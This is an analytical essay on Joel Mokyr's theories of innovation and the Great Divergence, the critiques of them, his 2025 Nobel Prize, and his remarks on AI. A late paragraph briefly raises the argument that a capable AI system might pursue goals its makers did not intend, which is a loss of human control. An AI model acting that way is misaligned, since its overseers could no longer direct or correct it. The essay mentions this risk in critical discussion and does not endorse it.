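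Mokyr used the term cultural entrepreneurs for people who change what many others believe, and gave a chapter each to Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton. Bacon argued that knowledge should serve human needs and that scientists should test one another's explanations. He also made the study of nature respectable by presenting it as the study of God's laws. Newton showed that modern scientists could go beyond the ancients.

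Their ideas spread through the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars across Europe who kept in touch by letter and print. A scholar who kept a discovery secret gained no reputation from it, so ambitious scholars published, and others could check and use their work. Nobody planned this system of open science. Its members came to judge claims by mathematics, experiments and careful observation instead of by the authority of old books.

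Political fragmentation protected these scholars. Mokyr had already argued that inventors could escape a conservative state by moving to another, and he now applied the same argument to thinkers with heretical ideas. The philosopher David Hume had made a similar point in 1742. Small states alone would have given each thinker a small audience, but educated Europeans shared Latin, a classical education and a Christian heritage, so a book published in one country could find readers across Europe.

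China had one large state. Its officials had spent years memorizing ancient texts for the civil service examinations, so they had good reason to resist anyone who challenged those texts. Mokyr did not think this outcome was inevitable. He wondered what would have happened if Mohism, an ancient school interested in logic and science, had survived its rivalry with Confucianism.

### Objections and replies

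The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2021), in *Culture and institutions*, admired the book but thought it placed too much weight on a few extraordinary people. He asked why, if a Bacon or a Newton was enough, none of the great thinkers of ancient Greece had started modern growth. Printing does not explain the difference, because China had movable type in the 11th century. Hodgson wanted more about institutions and outside shocks. Bacon grew up in the aftermath of the Reformation, Newton lived through revolution and a Dutch invasion, and Hodgson suspected that such upheavals made people more open to new ideas.

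He also disliked the phrase "market for ideas", which he counted more than 60 times in the book. Most ideas are nobody's property, and people exchange them without a contract. He thought the metaphor hid the organized authority that science needs, since nobody can check more than a tiny part of what scientists know.

In *Institutions, ideas and economic change* (2021), Mokyr replied that much of the economic analysis of markets still applies even though ideas have no price. He also wrote that cultural entrepreneurs were rarely indispensable. They may have sped up events and influenced their direction, but their success was also a sign that Europe was already open to new ideas. This answers the criticism that his account relies on too few people, but it makes Bacon and Newton less important as causes and the political setting more important. Europe was already politically fragmented and shared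 Latin as a scholarly language in the Middle Ages, so these two conditions cannot by themselves explain why the change came after 1500. Mokyr attributes the timing to printing, the weakening of the Church, and the voyages and inventions of 1450–1550, which gave people reason to believe in progress.

Enrico Spolaore (2019), in *Commanding Nature by Obeying Her*, a review essay published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2020, found the book persuasive but doubted Mokyr's view that continental Europe would eventually have industrialized without Britain's example. He thought this view was hard to square with Mokyr's insistence that small accidents could have changed the outcome. Science reached a wider public in Britain than in France, where it stayed largely within an elite for most of the 18th century. Following the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, Spolaore suggested that growing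 respect for business in Britain helped scholars, manufacturers and craftsmen to work together. He had also found in earlier research that industrialization spread first to populations more closely related to the English, which suggests that the ability to learn from Britain mattered.

Jan de Vries (2020), in *Symposium*, questioned whether a lack of knowledge had held growth back. Europe's economy had grown substantially before the Industrial Revolution as people worked more, bought more and became more skilled, and science contributed little to growth until later. De Vries thought this earlier growth might have encouraged people to study nature, so that culture and the economy developed together. Koschnick's finding that technical works began to benefit from propositional knowledge around 1740 supports Mokyr on timing, but does not rule out that a richer economy had paid for that knowledge.

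The economist Brad DeLong, who reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Economic history* (2016), preferred Allen's explanation. Econlib quotes him summarizing it as high wages driven by imperialism, cheap coal near canals and a large export market for textiles. But the bookseller World of Books quotes him as saying that the book "is certainly making me rethink". Econlib's reviewer, Arnold Kling, doubted that coal, canals and trade could start such a long period of growth.

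In his 2017 article, Mokyr answered historians who attribute Europe's wealth to empire and slavery. He did not deny that Europeans had exploited other people, but argued that growth was not a transfer from losers to winners, because one person can use knowledge without leaving less of it for others. This is a good reply to the claim that Europe grew rich simply by plunder, but it does not answer Berg and Hudson's argument that colonial trade created the demand for new skills and machines.

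Mokyr received the 2015 Balzan Prize in economic history for his work on the European economy and the roots of technological change. In 2018 the American Economic Association named him a Distinguished Fellow, and *A Culture of Growth* shared the Social Science History Association's Allan Sharlin Memorial Award. He won a teaching prize in 2019. In 2021 the data company Clarivate put him on its annual list of heavily cited researchers who might win a Nobel Prize.

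### Clans and corporations

In *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr argued that Europe was no more ready than China for science-based growth before 1500. *Two Paths to Prosperity* puts the start of the divergence several centuries earlier. It also gives institutions a much larger role, as Hodgson had wanted, and builds on a 2010 article by Greif and Tabellini about cooperation in Europe and China.

According to Angry Bear's *Review of “Two paths to prosperity”* (2025), the book says that no informed observer in AD 1000 would have expected Europe to pull ahead. China then had about 100 million people, advanced farming and a capital, Kaifeng, with about a million inhabitants. By 1850 Chinese output per person was one fifth of Britain's, and the Chinese state collected less than 2% of national output in taxes.

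Greif, Tabellini and Mokyr trace this reversal to how people cooperated when the state did not provide what they needed. In China they relied increasingly on clans, groups that traced their descent to a common ancestor. A clan looked after its poor, settled disputes and shared risks, but it mostly helped its own members. In Europe people formed corporations, the book's term for any lasting association of largely unrelated people under formal rules. These included monasteries, guilds, universities and self-governing towns.

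The Catholic Church helped cause the difference. It discouraged cousin marriage, polygamy and other practices that held large families together, and it was a model of an organization that outlived its members. Confucian teaching supported the authority of fathers and the worship of ancestors.

A clan can rely on family loyalty, but strangers who work together need written rules and impartial judges. The book argues that Europeans therefore developed stronger commercial law, and that towns and other corporations gained enough power to limit their rulers through parliaments. Universities let scholars work outside the state's direct control. Chinese schools mainly prepared students for the examinations, so a great deal of education produced little useful knowledge.

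Most of the evidence comes from other scholars' research on marriage, law, migration and schooling. The Common Reader's *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't* gives several examples. European courts moved towards treating people alike, while Chinese punishments depended on who the person was. Europeans married later and often moved away from relatives, and the modern business corporation came late to China. In recent surveys, people with Confucian values are more likely to support autocracy. These facts fit the theory, but with only two main cases it is hard to tell which of the many differences between Europe and China mattered most. Clark raised the same problem about *The Lever of Riches* in 1993.

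Early reviews were favourable. The reviewer for The Common Reader found the book repetitive in places but "undeniably compelling". Filippo Gaddo (2026), reviewing it for the Society of Professional Economists, called it a major contribution but thought the ending was hurried. He also found the title misleading, because Europe's path led to prosperity much earlier and went further.

China's recent growth, which the book covers hurriedly, is also the hardest thing for its theory to explain. China had 23% of the world's people and 3% of its output in 1978, but by 2019 it produced 18% of world output. Family networks survived Mao's rule, and many private firms still depend on them. The book attributes China's rapid growth to market reforms, foreign technology and a capable state. Gaddo adds that catching up is easier than continuing to innovate at the frontier. But Chinese companies already lead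 in batteries and electric cars, so medieval history is no longer enough to support the argument that clans and a powerful central state hold back innovation.

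## The 2025 Nobel Prize and his public views on growth and AI

On 13 October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Mokyr half of that year's 11 million Swedish kronor economics prize. Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Peter Howitt of Brown University shared the other half. Mokyr told Freakonomics Radio, in *This Is How Progress Happens* (2026), that he had drawn up his own list of likely winners and was not on it. Work in economic history had won in both previous years, and he thought a third win in a row was impossible. He also said he would not have voted for himself, because he knew where he had cut corners.

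### What the prize was for

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Mokyr half of the prize mainly for his argument in *The Gifts of Athena* about knowing why techniques work (*They show how new technology can drive sustained growth*, 2025). Northwestern University's *Nobel laureates illuminate the world* lists his three requirements for growth as useful knowledge, mechanical competence and institutions that favour technological progress.

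The prize committee's background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), explained these requirements. For the first, it gave the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century doctor who found that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and the committee thought his idea might have spread sooner if he had been able to. The second refers to Britain's skilled craftsmen, and the third to resistance from people harmed by new technology. The committee thought the British Parliament had helped overcome this resistance by giving interest groups a place to reach compromises.

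Aghion and Howitt won for a mathematical model of creative destruction, which they published in 1992. In the model, a company that invents a better product takes the market from the company selling the old one, and a patent lets it charge more than its costs until another company invents something better. The longer a company expects to stay ahead, the more it spends on research, but when every company spends more, each one stays ahead for less time. Research spending settles where these two effects balance.

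In the simplest version of the model, average growth is

growth rate = λ × n × ln γ

where n is the number of researchers, λ the number of innovations each makes in an average year, and γ the factor by which one innovation multiplies productivity. If the whole economy makes one innovation every five years and each raises productivity by 10%, growth averages about 1.9% a year.

In the model, a free market can also produce too little research or too much. New inventions build on old ones, so an invention stays useful to society after its maker has stopped earning anything from it. This is a reason to subsidize research. But a company can capture a whole market with a product that is only slightly better, and then most of its profit is money that its rival used to make. Which effect is larger depends on the market.

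Mokyr worked from historical sources and did not use a model of this kind. Aghion and Howitt treat λ and γ as fixed numbers, so in their model growth continues for as long as people do research. Mokyr asked why research began to produce results so reliably, when for most of history it had not. Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, makes a similar distinction, crediting Aghion and Howitt with explaining growth in advanced economies and Mokyr with explaining the tightening link between theory and practice.

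Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, called the laureates' work largely a collection of "anthropocentric stories" and complained that it avoids explaining why sustained growth is desirable. Mokyr did give reasons in interviews after the prize. He told Kulke that average life expectancy has doubled worldwide since the 1870s, and told Freakonomics Radio that people who think the world has grown enough forget the problems that only new technology can solve.

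### Are the easy inventions used up?

Robert Gordon, an economist in Mokyr's department, thinks the best years of invention are over. In his view, electricity, running water and the car changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he estimated that after 1970 total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain, grew at barely a third of its 1920–1970 rate. He also expects "headwinds" such as public debt and an ageing population. The economist Luigi Zingales, who co-hosts Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, remembers hearing Gordon and Mokyr debate this in New York in about 2013.

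Those who share Gordon's view often say that inventors have picked the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr accepts that useful inventions would become scarcer if science stood still, but he argues that science builds ladders, making inventions that were once out of reach easy. He adds that the best inventions may be among the hardest to reach, and that the range of possible inventions is still growing.

The strongest evidence against him comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers, which in the formula above gives λ × ln γ. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the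 country must double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

Medicine shows the same pattern. CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a business school's summary of Mokyr's March 2026 speech in Shanghai, reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years since 1950. Newer evidence on science in general is less clear. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the mid-20th century, but other researchers argue that much of the decline comes from records with missing references.

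Mokyr presented the drug figures in his prize lecture, along with the counterargument that individual firms may run out of good ideas while young firms replace them and keep innovation going. On the podcast he said there is "no evidence whatsoever that people will ever run out of ideas". That is probably true, but Bloom and his co-authors claim only that ideas take more and more research effort to find. Their figures also cover decades in which scientists already had tools such as lasers and ever faster computers, yet each researcher still achieved less. So Mokyr's argument explains why growth has continued, but not how it can continue once the number of researchers stops rising. AI could matter a great deal here if it can do research without more people.

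Mokyr's other reply is that the growth figures are wrong. He told Aventine, in *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), that statisticians designed national income accounts for an economy that produced mostly wheat and steel. GPS and WhatsApp are worth a lot to their users but hardly count in GDP because they are free. He also cites anaesthesia, which had a tiny effect on GDP even though hardly anyone would agree to have an appendix out without it at any price. This example also weakens his argument, because it shows that GDP missed enormous gains in the 19th century too. Mismeasurement can explain the recent slowdown only if it has become worse.

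In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth looked at the history of three fears: that machines would take people's jobs, that they would make life less human and, conversely, that invention would run out. They accepted that new machines could hurt workers in the short run, but not that machines would end work. Even David Ricardo, a leading 19th-century economist, had been wrong to think that machinery would reduce the demand for labour. They also noted that forecasts tend to look at existing jobs because nobody can list the ones that do not exist yet.

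Workers can wait decades to benefit from new technology, as English wages between the 1760s and the 1830s show. Mokyr told Conversations with Tyler, in *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), that the Industrial Revolution was very good for the grandchildren of the people who lived through it.

### The prize lecture

Mokyr (2025) returned to the dispute with Gordon in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, his Stockholm lecture of 8 December. He began with diminishing returns, which he called the "curse of concavity". An economy can grow by accumulating capital, trading more, improving its institutions or inventing. Growth from the first three slows down. When two countries begin to trade, both gain at once, but each further cut in the cost of trading adds less, and the cost cannot fall below zero. Similarly, a country that already has good courts and secure property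 gains little from making them slightly better.

Mokyr thought invention could escape the curse because science and technology improve each other. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and this work led to the steam engine. Mokyr told Aventine that 19th-century scientists studying steam engines worked out the laws of thermodynamics, which Rudolf Diesel used to design a better engine. New instruments have often had the largest effects. Joseph Jackson Lister's microscope lens of 1830 removed the distortions that blurred earlier images, so biologists could see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography has led to more than 20 Nobel Prizes and helped reveal the structure of DNA. In the printed lecture, which Conversable Economist quotes, Mokyr added the laser, which physicists used to detect gravitational waves in 2015.

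These examples show that the feedback still operates. But because Mokyr chose successes and did not estimate how often such tools appear, they do not show that it is strong enough to offset the rising cost of research.

Mokyr was much less confident about institutions. He said innovation needs rewards for talented people, who must be free to challenge accepted views. He said it also needs a market for ideas that nobody dominates, freedom for scientists to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. He thought the rewards were better than ever, because there were no Nobel Prizes and few well-paid research posts before 1900.

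The other conditions worried him. Competition between countries encourages science, as the American reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed, but it can also end in a war like that of 1914. He feared that tariffs would slow progress, that populists would treat scientists as just another elite, and that false beliefs would spread on social media. He also thought hostility to immigrants would drive scientists out of the United States. Mokyr, himself an immigrant, spoke about immigration again in a 2026 convocation speech at Northwestern, saying that America's mixture of peoples is what makes it American. The Carnegie Corporation of New York quoted the speech when it named him one of its Great Immigrants that year.

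Cuts to American research funding troubled him less, at least for the world as a whole. He told Aventine that they would mostly move innovation to China and Europe, which is his old argument about political fragmentation. The country that loses its scientists would still be worse off.

Near the end of the lecture, Mokyr said that the most serious headwind was stupidity and not, as Gordon believed, debt or ageing. Yet a few weeks earlier he had told Aventine that debt and demographic change were among the gravest dangers facing humanity, along with climate change. In the printed lecture, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in July 2026, he wrote that growth is "not only sustainable but in fact inevitable" if humanity is to cope with climate change and ageing. This shows only that people need growth. Mokyr seems to have known that they might not get it, because he ended by saying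 there is no guarantee that institutions will respond in time.

In the lecture, Mokyr based his optimism on past patterns of invention continuing. Yet according to IVA's *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!*, he had made that claim about history to a Swedish audience the day before, on the grounds that life today is so different from life in the past. He may have meant that history offers few specific lessons while its broad patterns still hold, but he did not say how to tell which patterns those are.

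At the Nobel banquet two days after the lecture, Mokyr said of the future of technology, "You ain't seen nothin' yet!" He also spoke of "unprecedented existential threats", by which he meant mainly global warming and an ageing population, according to Kulke and The Brussels Times' *Science knows no borders when the Nobel Prize is awarded*, and he did not include AI among them.

### AI, October 2025 to November 2026

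Two days after the prize announcement, Mokyr told Marketplace that he did not share the "apocalyptic view" that AI would replace the human race (*Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*, 2025). He called AI another tool for research and expected none of the pessimistic predictions to come true. But he worried about its speed. Earlier technologies, he said, had spread slowly enough for labour relations and the organization of work to adjust, but if institutions fell behind this time, "societies could be in trouble". He recommended flexible training so that people whose skills become obsolete can move to other work.

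In November he told Aventine that predicting AI's effects now would be like asking Thomas Newcomen how his steam engine would change the world. He hoped it would let teachers and doctors treat each person as an individual. He did not expect abundance, and said he would be quite happy if AI merely kept society from getting worse. He did not fear mass unemployment either. People are having fewer children and working fewer hours over their lives, so he expected a shortage of workers, and he thought new occupations would keep appearing, as video game design had. That is the argument of the 2015 paper, and it depends on people being better than machines at enough of the new jobs. We cannot tell from history whether they will be, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of work.

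In the Nobel Week interview of 6 December, *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, he compared AI to the telescope. Galileo could not have discovered Jupiter's moons without one, and Mokyr expected AI to transform physics, chemistry, biology and economics in the same way. He asked who would control and regulate AI, and expected fiction and reality to become harder to tell apart. He also thought the world would find it very hard to cope with climate change without AI, because he had little hope of a political agreement on fossil fuels.

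In the lecture two days later, he called AI a "fabulous" research assistant and read out praise of AI that ChatGPT had written in under 20 seconds. A better example of AI's usefulness in research was GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that had identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

By early 2026 he expected more of AI, telling Freakonomics Radio that its power to speed up science might make it one of the greatest revolutions since the printing press. He agreed that people could misuse it, and probably already did, but said the same was true of the first axes. In Kulke's profile that spring, he made his most sweeping claim, that "AI cannot replace human intelligence". He asked whether AI could write a symphony out of unrequited love, as Berlioz did, or a novel about living under foreign rule.

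In July, according to *Нобелевский лауреат Мокир* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he complained that AI was getting all the attention. He thought technologies that extended human life by half would contribute more to the economy than AI, if they arrived. He said the availability of skilled people would determine how fast that happened, because good ideas always attract money. He gave the example of the early railways, which had plenty of capital but too few engineers.

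That month more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in *We Must Act Now* (2026). Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organizers, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Mokyr had expressed the same worry to Marketplace, but the signatories drew a more urgent conclusion and called for new policies and institutions.

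In November 2026 Mokyr said on *Capitalisn't* that AI investment worried him a great deal and looked like "something of a speculative bubble", though he considered this normal for a new technology. According to the Chicago Booth Review, he thinks a reckoning is likely but that AI development should still go faster, because climate change and ageing are urgent problems. In a conversation with Krugman (2026), published as *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein likewise called the AI boom "probably a bubble" but expected AI to raise productivity significantly.

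Mokyr's worries about control of AI are about the people who own, regulate or misuse it. He has said little about the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems, beyond his remark to Marketplace and a joke to Kulke that people who fear robot overlords watch too many science fiction films. In the lecture and his interviews with Marketplace, Aventine and the Nobel organization, he does not answer the argument that a capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. He told Kulke that technology is only a tool and "always separate from you", but that assumes advanced AI will remain a tool, which is the point in dispute. If institutions adapt as slowly as he fears, they would struggle with this danger too, which makes his call to go faster harder to defend.

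Mokyr's comparison of AI with the telescope does not fit all of his own examples. Galileo used his telescope to see Jupiter's moons but did the reasoning himself, whereas GNoME identified new crystal structures, which is part of a researcher's work. Mokyr's claim that AI cannot replace human intelligence is also broader than his argument for it, because his questions to Kulke about symphonies and novels concern feelings and experience, not whether AI could take over much of the thinking in science.

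It is also unclear what growth figures would persuade Mokyr that he was wrong. The Nobel Prize background paper notes that growth has fallen in recent decades despite promising technological advances. He could reply that electricity and steel also took decades to raise growth, and he already argues that GDP misses much of how people benefit from new technology.
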